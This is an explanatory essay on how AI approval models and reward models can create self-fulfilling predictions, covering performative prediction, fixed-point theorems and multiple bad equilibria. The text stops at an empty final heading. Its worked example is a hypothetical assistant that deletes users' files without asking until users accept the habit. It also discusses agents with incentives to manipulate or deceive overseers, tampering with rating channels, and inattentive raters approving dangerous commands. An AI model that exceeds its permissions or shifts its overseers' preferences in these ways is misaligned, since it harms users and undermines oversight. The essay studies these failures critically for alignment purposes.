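# Self-Fulfilling Predictions of Approval: Which Equilibria Arise and How to Remove the Bad Ones

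## How a prediction of approval can change the approval

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that comes true partly because somebody made it or acted on it. The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an invented bank. The bank is solvent and would have lasted for years, but it collapses because enough depositors believe a rumour of insolvency and withdraw their savings. Merton contrasted the rumour with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect the comet's orbit.

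An AI system that learns from human ratings learns to predict which of its actions people will approve of, and then acts on those predictions. People get used to what the system does, and sometimes they see the prediction itself. Either can change what they approve of. So a prediction that people will accept one of the system's habits may help make them accept it, and a prediction that they will reject the same habit might also have come true. Economists have long faced this problem with public forecasts, and their questions apply here too: whether any forecast stays correct once people react to it, whether several do, and which of them people end up with.

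### Approval models

An approval model is a learned function that predicts how people will rate an action. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into three parts: collecting human preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model to score well on the reward model. A reward model is an approval model used as a training signal.

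The preferences usually come from comparisons in which a labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train the reward model to give that answer the higher score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that developers commonly link scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer answer 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

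All of this assumes that approval exists before it is measured. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, describes ratings as noisy and partial observations of an underlying utility function. That simplification seems fair when the raters are new to the system, but it becomes less fair the more their tastes depend on what the system has been doing.

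Paul Christiano, who with colleagues trained Atari-playing agents on human comparisons in 2017, also proposed using predicted approval more directly. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, and needs no other goal.

Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* that the proposal is appealing because it would remove an incentive to manipulate the human. An agent that tries to maximise the evaluation a human will eventually give has a reason to deceive or brainwash that human. An approval-directed agent submits each plan to the human as he or she is now, and that human would disapprove of a plan to brainwash them. In practice a learned model has to judge the plans, because no person could inspect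 every one, and Byrnes asks what happens when the model and the human disagree. He doubts Christiano's methods for building such agents but thinks the basic idea may be worth saving. Christiano noted that the version that learns from examples is circular. To predict the overseer's later ratings, the agent must also predict its own actions, because those ratings depend on what it does now.

### The loop

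That circularity becomes a loop when developers keep collecting ratings. The approval model predicts how people will rate an action, the agent acts on the prediction, and people rate what it did. The developer then retrains by fitting the next approval model to those ratings.

How quickly a system's predictions of approval can affect the ratings used for training depends on when those ratings are collected. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes offline training, which uses a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand, from online training, which collects more preferences during training. With a fixed set, the new system cannot alter the ratings it trains on. But its predictions can still slowly affect ratings from one product generation to the next, since next year's raters will have spent a year using this year's assistant.

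*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a similar loop mathematically. In each round, a generative model offers users several candidates, users tend to pick the one that best fits their current tastes, and the developer retrains the model on those picks. Users' tastes then shift slightly towards the average of the new model's output. When the training data consisted only of users' picks, a candidate with a large enough initial lead in both the model's output and users' tastes took over completely. The paper assumes this shift in tastes, though it cites experiments in which biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions.

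Machine-learning researchers study such loops under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes the field's central object as a distribution map, a function from the deployed model to the data that people then produce. For a single action with yes-or-no ratings, a much simpler function is enough. The response map, T, takes the approval rate that a model predicts and returns the approval rate that results once the agent acts on that prediction. If a model predicts 50% approval and 55% of raters then approve, T(0.50) = 0.55. A fixed point, or equilibrium, is a prediction a for which T(a) = a. It comes true when the agent acts on it, so retraining gives no reason to change it.

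### How predictions reach the raters

A prediction can change ratings if the raters see it. Many labelling tools show people a machine's suggested label and ask them to confirm or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much such suggestions influence people. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination with themes from a list. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Working unaided, the crowd agreed with 40% of the tags that GPT-4 proposed. When the workers could see GPT-4's proposals, agreement rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them, and a notice that the tags came from an AI did not prevent the rise.

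The workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions still seem to have worked carefully. They spent longer on each excerpt than the unaided group, although they also had an extra question to answer, and they did about as well on comprehension checks. But their labels made GPT-4 appear much more accurate. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and wrongly added tags, was 0.47 against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its tags were the same in both comparisons. The task left a lot of room for interpretation, and unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so the effect would probably be smaller for a question with a clear answer.

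Raters who never see a prediction can still respond to the conduct it produces. If an assistant does something most of the time, people may come to regard it as normal, and then as acceptable. The evidence for this comes from research on how people judge other people. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants, who judged various behaviours before and after learning that either 20% or 80% of people engaged in them. Participants became more favourable towards behaviours they learned were common and less favourable towards those they learned were rare, and the shift was larger for common behaviours. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports the same tendency.

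How far this carries over to an AI agent is uncertain. Deutchman and colleagues found weaker effects for harmful acts than for matters of fairness or convention. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* reports that acceptability rises with the number of different individuals who do something, rather than with how often it happens, and that the effect is clearest for morally neutral acts. One assistant that does the same thing a thousand times might therefore do little to make it acceptable, unless people see copies of it doing so on all their colleagues' machines. In the cooperation games of *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, participants mostly punished partners who failed to cooperate, whatever the majority did, and did not punish behaviour merely for being unusual.

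A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, arranges extra follow-up, and so prevents the readmission. Similarly, raters who dislike having their approval predicted could withhold it.

Tampering with the rating channel is a separate problem. An agent tampers when it corrupts the process that produces or records ratings, for example by editing the log or hiding its actions from the rater. *REALab* (2020), a study of tampering, separates the feedback a developer uses for training from the true reward the developer cares about, and stresses that the feedback may be corrupt. When raters see a suggestion or grow used to a habit, nobody has corrupted the process, because the raters still judge the real action sincerely and the log records their ratings accurately.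 The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since *REALab* also lists malleable human preferences among the reasons feedback is open to influence.

More importantly for the loop, nobody has to intend the influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems that people train and deploy will affect human preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise describes preference change as a possible byproduct of optimisation. This limits the protection that Byrnes describes. An approval-directed agent would drop a plan to brainwash its overseer, because the present overseer objects. But an agent that repeats what it did last week isn't trying to manipulate anyone, and last week's actions may already have changed what the present overseer approves of.

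### An assistant that deletes old files

For example, an assistant that manages people's computers sometimes has the chance to delete old files without asking. Its approval model predicts that a share a of raters will approve, and the assistant deletes with probability a. If the predicted approval is 0.60, it deletes 60% of the time it has the chance. Christiano's agent would instead always choose the option with the higher predicted rating. Matching the probability to the prediction makes the assistant's behaviour change more gradually as the prediction changes, and is more like a language model that picks among its possible outputs at random, favouring those with better scores.

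The independent approval rate, s, is the share of raters who would approve of the deletion if they knew neither the prediction nor the assistant's usual conduct. Here s = 0.3, so 70% would object. The influence weight, k, is the share of the rating that depends on the prediction or on the usual conduct. Here k = 0.8, and all of that influence comes from the usual conduct, because raters never see the number a, only the behaviour that follows from it.

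Custom works as follows. A rater recalls two past occasions at random. If the assistant deleted files on both, the rater takes deletion to be normal and approves. If it held back on both, the rater disapproves. If the two occasions differ, the rater recalls another pair, and carries on until a pair agrees. Both occasions show a deletion with probability a², and both show restraint with probability (1−a)², so the chance that the first agreeing pair shows deletion is a²/(a² + (1−a)²). Adding the independent part gives the response map:

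T(a) = (1−k)s + k · a²/(a² + (1−a)²)

With the chosen numbers, the independent part contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 regardless of what the assistant does. Suppose the model predicts 0.60. Out of every 100 pairs that a rater might recall, 36 show two deletions, 16 show two cases of restraint, and the rater discards the other 48 as mixed. The rater therefore concludes that deletion is customary with probability 36/52, or about 0.692. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.554, and adding 0.06 gives T(0.60) ≈ 0.614. Slightly more people approve than the model predicted. After retraining, the model predicts 0.614, and the assistant deletes a little more often. Whether and where this increase stops depends on the shape of T, which can have more than one fixed point.

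The example depends on the pair rule, which exaggerates the habit. With a 60% habit, a rater who recalled a single occasion would approve through custom 60% of the time, but one who needs two occasions that agree would do so 69% of the time. The experiments on common behaviour support the direction of the effect but do not establish this exaggeration. The formula also treats deletion and restraint symmetrically, whereas Deutchman and colleagues found a larger shift for common behaviours. The influence weight of 0.8 was set high to make the effects easy to see. It may well be too high for a real assistant of this kind, because deleting somebody's files is closer to harm than to etiquette.

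The independent rate is the standard for judging whether an outcome is bad. A bad equilibrium is a fixed point at which people mostly approve of an action that independent raters would mostly reject, or the reverse. Approval that comes from familiarity can still be legitimate, since people are entitled to change their minds. But the raters in this example have learned only what the assistant usually does, and nothing new about the value of their files.

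### Why accurate predictions prove little

In the file example, the natural check on an approval model, comparing its predictions with the ratings that come in, favours the wrong model. When the model predicts 0.60, the resulting approval is 0.614, an error of 1.4 percentage points. Suppose a rival model predicts 0.30, which is exactly the approval that independent raters give. The assistant then deletes on 30% of occasions, custom favours deletion with probability 0.09/0.58 ≈ 0.155, and the resulting approval is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.155 ≈ 0.184. The rival's error is almost 12 points. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the rival and keep the model that predicts twice the approval that independent raters give.

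Merton observed in 1948 that a prophet can always cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens examine this problem in automated systems. They imagine a police department whose crime-prediction software has a bug that makes it pick "hotspots" at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots. The patrols record more crime there, so the predictions look good and the captain trusts them more. King and Mertens call this a case of "errors without error signals". Another captain rotates different officers through the hotspots without adding patrols, finds no extra crime, and realises that something is wrong. The second captain could notice the error because rotating officers, unlike adding patrols, does not increase the amount of crime recorded.

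They also distinguish predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it is judged. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder work, so that the pupil learns more, or may mark the same essay more kindly. The file example is like the kinder marking, because the deletions harm users as much as before and only the verdict on them has changed.

A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows how retraining can build this kind of error into a model that starts without it. A recommender system begins with unbiased estimates of users' interests. Each positive decision by the system raises the probability of a positive outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowers it by 20%. As the system retrains, it learns to predict outcomes that its own decisions have altered, and its estimates move away from users' underlying interests. After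 roughly 10,000 steps, the estimates settle at about 0.2 too high for one group of users and about 0.2 too low for the other. This error would not show up in a comparison with the outcome data, because the system has learned to predict those altered outcomes. Such data also contain no information about actions that the agent never takes.

Real approval logs can also mislead because people stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. The testers were in a test environment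 with nothing of their own to lose, and the result suggests inattention rather than a belief that dangerous commands are fine. An approval model can't distinguish the two from clicks alone. If it were trained on those sessions, it would predict that people approve of dangerous commands about 86% of the time, and the next batch of sessions would match that prediction.

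## When a prediction that comes true exists

Retraining can lead to an accurate prediction of approval only if one exists, and it isn't obvious that one does when people react to predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this doubt to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. A forecaster could correct the forecast for the public's reaction, but the public would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on.

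Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, assumed that a forecaster could predict an outcome correctly in private, and asked whether any forecast would still be correct once people had read it. In the same year, Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls. Both papers showed that, despite the regress, such a forecast exists if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and both stay within a bounded range.

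### The crossing argument

The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) sets out Simon's argument for a single approval rate. Suppose the response map T is plotted with the predicted rate on the horizontal axis and the resulting rate on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. The two rates are equal on the diagonal. At a predicted rate of 0, the curve is on or above the diagonal, because the resulting rate can't be below 0. At a predicted rate of 1, it is on or below the diagonal, because the resulting rate can't be above 1. If T is continuous, the curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and a prediction at that point comes true.

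Let g(a) = T(a) − a. Then g(0) = T(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = T(1) − 1 ≤ 0. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that g(a*) = 0 for some a* between 0 and 1, inclusive, and therefore T(a*) = a*.

In the file example, T(0) = 0.06 and T(1) = 0.06 + 0.80 = 0.86, and the formula has no jumps in between, so at least one prediction comes true. This argument doesn't limit how many do or guarantee that any of them is good.

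Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem also gives no reason to expect that retraining will reach a correct prediction. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about a forecaster who keeps adjusting the forecast to the last reaction until the adjustments die out. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake. Their theorem concerns whether a correct forecast exists, and one can exist even if the adjustments never converge on it. Retraining an approval model on its latest ratings is very much the process Buck had in mind, so it too may never converge on a correct prediction, even if one exists.

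A real approval model predicts the ratings of many actions, and these ratings can affect one another. For example, users who are used to an assistant deleting their old files may mind less when it archives their email. With n actions, a prediction is a list of n rates, or a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the response map takes the cube to itself. L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the crossing argument, which needs a single diagonal for a curve to cross. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) states the theorem this way: if C is a convex compact subset of n-dimensional space and G is a continuous map from C to itself, then G has at least one fixed point in C.

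A set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges, and convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both conditions matter. The cube of approval rates has no hole, but a thin ring does, so the ring is not convex. A quarter turn moves every point of the ring because the only point it leaves fixed, the centre, lies in the hole.

### Whether the premises hold

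Grunberg and Modigliani thought that their conditions normally hold in the social world. The bounds hold for approval rates, which must lie between 0 and 1, but they can fail for other quantities. If an outcome always exceeded its forecast by one unit, for example, no forecast would be correct. Similarly, a linear model by Moritz Hardt has no fixed point at one exact feedback strength. Convexity holds as long as the model may predict any rate, but fails if it may only predict "approve" or "reject". In that case, a single rater who always does the opposite of what the model predicts makes every prediction wrong.

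Continuity has drawn most of the criticism. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables, since people vote one way or the other and the number of votes is always whole. The dispute lasted for decades. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), and the cosmologist John Barrow insisted in *In short* (1998), a letter to the Times Higher Education, that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete things like choices.

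This version of the objection seems weak for approval rates. Each rater answers yes or no, but the probability of a yes can still change smoothly with the prediction, as it does in the file example. Suppose instead that the prediction fully determines the answer of each of 1,000 raters. The share who approve then moves in steps, but if the raters change their minds one at a time as the prediction rises, each step is only a tenth of a percentage point, and some prediction will come within one step of being right.

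The objection is much stronger when many people change their minds at the same point. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that the 1954 theorem has survived several attacks on its logic, but also cites Richard Henshel's 1995 view that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that the burden of Simon's proof isn't really mathematical. That seems right, because Brouwer's theorem isn't in dispute, and whether people's reactions contain jumps is an empirical question about their behaviour.

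The remaining premise is that the forecaster knows how people will react to the forecast. A correct forecast can exist even if nobody knows the response map, but a forecaster needs to know the map to publish that forecast on the first attempt. Grunberg and Modigliani, quoted at length in Rochberg's *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (1967), wrote that the reaction "can conceptually be known and taken into account". In practice it was hard to know. Rochberg cites a review of research on election polls that found no evidence of a large net effect on results but could not rule out small effects.

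Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would also need to know how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct figure. Suppose 60% of a club's members would come to a meeting if nobody forecast the turnout. Members who believe a forecast expect a crowd, and their chance of coming falls by half the predicted rate. If everyone believes the forecast, the correct figure is 40%, since 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. If only half of them believe it, the correct figure is 48%, and a forecaster who wrongly assumed that everyone would believe it would publish 40% when 50% would come.

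Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each error. If enough of them do the opposite of what they expect others to do, a correct public forecast is possible even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. If everyone copies what they expect others to do, a fully believed forecast can come true even where no correct private one was possible. Raters who follow custom are closer to the people who copy. Developers of an approval model also have an advantage over the forecaster of 1954, because they can try one prediction after another and see what happens.

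Reactions are harder to handle when people learn something from the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

A traffic example, which isn't Jordan's, shows one way that extra data can leave a forecaster with no correct prediction. The forecaster knows each morning whether there has been an accident on a bridge, and drivers know only the forecast delay. If the forecast is different on accident days, drivers can recognise those days, and just enough of them take another route to keep the delay the same as usual, so the forecasts should have been the same. But if the forecasts are the same, drivers can't tell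 which days have accidents, nobody takes the other route, and the delay on accident days is longer. No forecasting rule is therefore right on both kinds of day. The example depends on a coincidence, because the detours have to offset the effect of the accident exactly. Still, it shows that drivers can learn as much from a tiny difference between forecasts as from a large one, so a slight change in the forecast can change their behaviour abruptly. The same could happen with a labelling tool that displays its predictions, if raters treat them as clues to something they can't check themselves.

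### A forecast that can never be right

Suppose raters approve of an action 20% of the time if the predicted approval is at least 0.5, and 80% of the time otherwise. Then no prediction can be right, because any prediction of 0.5 or more results in approval of 0.2, and any lower prediction results in 0.8. The curve of T stays above the diagonal until 0.5, where it jumps from 0.8 to 0.2, and stays below the diagonal from there on, so the two never meet. A model retrained on only the latest ratings would alternate between predicting 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely.

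Jumps tend to appear when somebody acts on a prediction only past a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. An assistant could produce something like the 20/80 pattern if it carried out an action by default whenever predicted approval reached 50%, and people resented the default.

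If a higher prediction never lowers approval, T can only jump upward, and some prediction comes true however many jumps T has. This is a simple case of a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. To prove it, let c be the least upper bound of all predictions a for which T(a) ≥ a. For each of these, a ≤ T(a) ≤ T(c), so c ≤ T(c). Applying T to both sides gives T(c) ≤ T(T(c)), so T(c) is also one of these predictions and can't be larger than c. Therefore T(c) = c.

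Suppose the file assistant followed Christiano's rule and always took the option with the higher predicted rating. It would delete at every opportunity if predicted approval was at least 0.5, and never otherwise. The response map would then jump from 0.06 to 0.86 at the cutoff, and a prediction of 0.86 would still come true. A fixed point can therefore be missing when raters are contrary, but when they only follow custom, an accurate prediction always exists, though it may well be a bad one.

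### Predicting at random

If no single prediction is right, a model can still choose among several at random. Researchers usually state these results in terms of performative stability. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that a stable prediction is the same as a fixed point when the scoring rule is strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, such as squared error, only the true probability earns the best expected score.

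Farina and Perdomo extend the idea to mixtures. A mixture is a probability distribution over models, and the developer draws one model from it each time the system makes a prediction. People respond to the model drawn, not to the mixture. Write L(θ′, θ) for the average loss of model θ′ on the data that people produce when the developer deploys model θ. A mixture is ε-stable if, for every single replacement model θ′,

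average of L(θ, θ) ≤ average of L(θ′, θ) + ε,

where both averages are over models θ drawn from the mixture. In other words, no single model would have fitted the resulting data better by more than ε.

With the contrary raters, a model could predict 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. Approval is 80% after the lower prediction and 20% after the higher one, so the average prediction and the average approval rate are both 50%. The model's average squared error is 0.2561. The best single replacement, always predicting 0.50, would have an error of 0.25 on the same ratings. The gap is only 0.0061, so the mixture is nearly stable. Using 0.499 and 0.501 instead reduces the gap to about 0.0006.

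But each prediction is off by 0.31. When the model predicts 0.49, the true rate is 0.80, and when it predicts 0.51, the true rate is 0.20. Sorting the log by predicted rate would reveal these errors. The definition of a stable mixture doesn't rule them out because the replacement model has to give the same answer whichever prediction the raters were reacting to. Perdomo's form of calibration for random forecasts can also miss such errors. It requires forecasts to pass a set of checks, but in his example each check varies continuously with the predicted number, so it changes little between 0.49 and 0.51.

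Randomising works because average approval can change smoothly even where reactions jump. As the chance of predicting 0.49 rises from 0 to 1, average approval rises steadily through every value from 0.2 to 0.8. In *Calibeating* (2022), the result for deterministic forecasts is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem, and the result for random forecasts is equivalent to John von Neumann's minimax theorem about two-player games.

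A proof in Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses a game between developers and a critic. The developers choose a mixture, the critic chooses a replacement model, and the critic's score is the amount by which the replacement beats the mixture. If the developers knew the replacement in advance, they could deploy it themselves and hold the score to zero. For convex losses, a version of the minimax theorem implies that even when they have to choose first, some mixture keeps the score as close to zero as they like, however people react. Exactly zero may be out of reach, as it is with the contrary raters.

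Developers can find such a mixture without knowing the response map. Farina and Perdomo's method uses any no-regret learning algorithm, meaning one whose total loss over n rounds exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight by an amount R(n) that grows more slowly than n. The developers keep all n versions of the model and use one at random. The resulting mixture is, on average, R(n)/n-stable. This holds for every kind of reaction, because no-regret guarantees apply even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. Under squared error, refitting to all past ratings instead of only the latest batch has no regret. With the contrary raters, this algorithm would predict the running average of past ratings. That average tends to fall when it reaches 0.5 and rise when it is lower, so it ends up staying near 0.5.

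The number of deployments this takes is polynomial in 1/ε. Farina and Perdomo's later algorithm takes roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters. It uses the data from each deployment to rule out some of the remaining models. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better when ε is below 1/d. The improvement is large when ε is small, since reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of deployments, but it is smaller when d is large. With 4,000 trainable parameters and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 18,000 deployments, ignoring constant factors. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year.

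The guarantee also requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters. Farina and Perdomo construct a nonconvex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4. Training a large neural network isn't a convex problem, so the guarantee doesn't cover most reward models.

A nearly stable mixture can be the worst choice available. In an example of Perdomo's, the true rate is always 0.01 above the prediction for predictions up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. Mixing 0.5 equally with a number just above it gives forecasts that are right on average but explain none of the variation in outcomes, with a squared error of about 0.25. If a model always predicted 0, the event would happen 1% of the time, and the error would be 0.01. That model is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest error once its effect on the data is counted, but it isn't stable. With the contrary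 raters, no constant prediction has an error below 0.25, and mixing predictions close to 0.5 does almost no worse than that.

### When a stable prediction is hard to find

A developer who doesn't want to randomise needs a single stable model, and how hard it is to find depends on how strongly predictions influence people. Researchers measure this influence with ρ, which is how much the data shift when the model changes, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its best fit. For a single approval rate under squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the response map. In the file example, ρ is 1.6 because, near a prediction of 0.5, one extra point of predicted approval produces 1.6 extra points of actual approval.

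If ρ is below 1 and the loss is suitably well-behaved, retraining converges to the only stable model. Farina and Perdomo show that under similar conditions, even when ρ = 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture from their later algorithm gives a single model that is about as stable as the mixture.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly greater than 1, even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. PPAD is a class of search problems, including finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, in which a solution always exists but no one knows a method that is fast in every case. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would solve every problem in the class quickly. They also prove, without relying on any unproved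 assumption about PPAD, that a method that learns only by trying models and seeing what retraining would produce needs, in the worst case, a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These results concern the hardest cases with many parameters, and they don't make it hard to find a self-fulfilling prediction for a single approval rate. In the file example, a prediction of 0.5 leads to approval of 0.46. The curve is below the diagonal there, so it must cross the diagonal between 0 and 0.5. A prediction of 0.25 leads to 0.14, which narrows the search to between 0 and 0.25. After ten such trials, the remaining interval is less than a thousandth wide, even though ρ is well above 1.

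For an approval model that covers thousands of interacting actions, developers can't count on any general method to find a stable set of predictions in reasonable time. Their particular system might still be easy to solve, since real users may not react like the cases in a hardness proof. Developers could also add strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the model's parameters small, to push ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

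One prediction can settle at a bad value even while the model's other predictions keep changing with every round of retraining. This can happen with file deletion, for example, if approval of it depends mostly on how often the assistant deletes files and hardly at all on its other habits.

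## Why several predictions can each come true

The crossing argument shows that at least one prediction must come true in the file example, and three do. The number of predictions that can come true depends mainly on how steeply the response map rises.

Suppose the response map T is smooth and two different predictions, a and b, both come true. Then T(a) = a and T(b) = b, so g(x) = T(x) − x is zero at both. If the slope of T never exceeded 1 between them, g could never rise there, so it would have to stay at zero all the way from a to b. So either every prediction between a and b also comes true, or somewhere between them the slope of T is above 1, which means that actual approval rises by more than one point per extra point of predicted approval.

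A continuous map that never rises has exactly one fixed point. T(a) − a falls as a increases, so it can't be zero twice, and the crossing argument shows that it is zero at least once. The club whose members stay away when they expect a crowd has a falling map, and 40% was the only forecast that would be correct if members believed it.

A unique fixed point can still be a bad one. Suppose the raters in the file example resented the assistant's habits, so that the part of the rating that depends on conduct was 1 − a. Then T(a) = 0.06 + 0.8(1 − a), and the only fixed point is 0.86/1.8, or about 0.478. Nearly half of raters would approve of an action that only 30% would approve of independently.

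### The three fixed points of the file example

With the original pair rule, the response map is T(a) = 0.06 + 0.8 · a²/(a² + (1−a)²). Setting T(a) = a and multiplying out gives

2a³ − 2.92a² + 1.12a − 0.06 = 0.

A cubic equation has at most three solutions, and here all three lie between 0 and 1. The slope of the map at any prediction is

T′(a) = 1.6a(1−a) / (a² + (1−a)²)².

| Prediction that comes true | Slope there | Approval from independent views | Approval from custom | Difference from the independent rate of 30% |
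|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.12 | 6.0 points | 0.4 points | 24 points too low |
| 0.570 | 1.51 | 6.0 points | 51.0 points | 27 points too high |
| 0.826 | 0.45 | 6.0 points | 76.6 points | 53 points too high |

The slope exceeds 1 for predictions between about 0.30 and 0.70. The middle fixed point lies in that range, and the other two lie outside it, one on each side.

When the predicted approval rate is 0.826, the assistant deletes old files on 83% of occasions. If a rater recalls two occasions and they match, both are deletions 96% of the time. As a result, 83% of raters approve and the prediction comes true, though only 30% would approve if they knew nothing about the assistant's habits. The equilibria at 0.826 and 0.570 are both bad, but retraining tends to move predictions away from 0.570.

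The low fixed point, 0.064, is wrong in the other direction because it understates independent approval. It doesn't count as a bad equilibrium, since most people reject deletion there and most independent raters would too. But about 24 in every 100 raters would have approved on their own judgement and instead reject deletion because the assistant hardly ever does it. A developer who took the ratings at face value would conclude that almost nobody wants the feature, when nearly a third of people do.

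The multiple fixed points depend on raters exaggerating the habit. If raters recalled a single occasion instead of a matching pair, the response map would be T(a) = 0.06 + 0.8a. This line has slope 0.8, so its only fixed point is 0.30, the independent rate. For any influence weight k below 1, the only fixed point is still the independent rate s, because (1−k)s + ka = a only when a = s. So raters could give custom a lot of weight without creating a bad equilibrium, as long as they responded to it in proportion. If k were exactly 1, T(a) would equal a, and every prediction would come true. Experiments haven't established that raters exaggerate the habit, so how often real approval models have several fixed points is an open question.

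With the pair rule, though, the result doesn't depend much on the independent rate. If k stays at 0.8, there are three fixed points whenever s is between about 0.12 and 0.88. An action that 13% of independent raters approve could settle at 73% approval, and one that 87% approve could settle at 27%. If s is only 0.10, the map is just as steep, but the only fixed point is at about 2%, because the map stays below the diagonal after first crossing it. A slope above 1 is therefore necessary for several fixed points but not sufficient.

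### Strategic complementarity

Strategic complementarity means that when others put in more effort, it becomes worthwhile for each person to put in more too. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) used this idea to explain how an economy could get stuck with low output. In the paper's model, identical players each choose a level of effort, and a curve gives one player's best choice for each level chosen by everyone else. The players are in equilibrium where this curve meets the diagonal.

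Cooper and John prove that there can be several such equilibria only if the curve rises somewhere and has a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Neither condition guarantees several equilibria, but a slope above 1 at an equilibrium does. The curve passes from below the diagonal to above it at that point. Since it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, it must cross again on each side. In the file example, the slope of 1.51 at 0.570 therefore means there are other fixed points both above and below.

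They also describe John Bryant's model of an economy, in which the curve runs along the diagonal. Output depends on the lowest effort anyone puts in, so each person does best by matching everyone else, and every level of effort up to some limit is an equilibrium.

Complementarity also produces a multiplier. A small change that raises the whole response map by one point moves a fixed point by about 1/(1 − slope) points, because the first change in approval leads to further ones. Suppose independent approval of deletion rises from 30% to 35%. With a weight of 0.2 on independent views, this raises the map by one point, the high fixed point by about 1.7 points, and the low one by about 1.2. Both fixed points move far less than the five-point change in independent opinion, so ratings collected at either one are a poor guide to changes in what people would think independently.

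The raters in the file example don't coordinate, and they gain nothing by agreeing. The complementarity works through the assistant. When some raters approve of deletion, the model predicts more approval, the assistant deletes more often, and other raters get used to it. Cooper and John's ranking of outcomes doesn't carry over either. In their model, everyone prefers the equilibrium with the most effort if each player's effort benefits the others, but more approval of deletion isn't in itself better for anyone.

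### Employers who are right about workers

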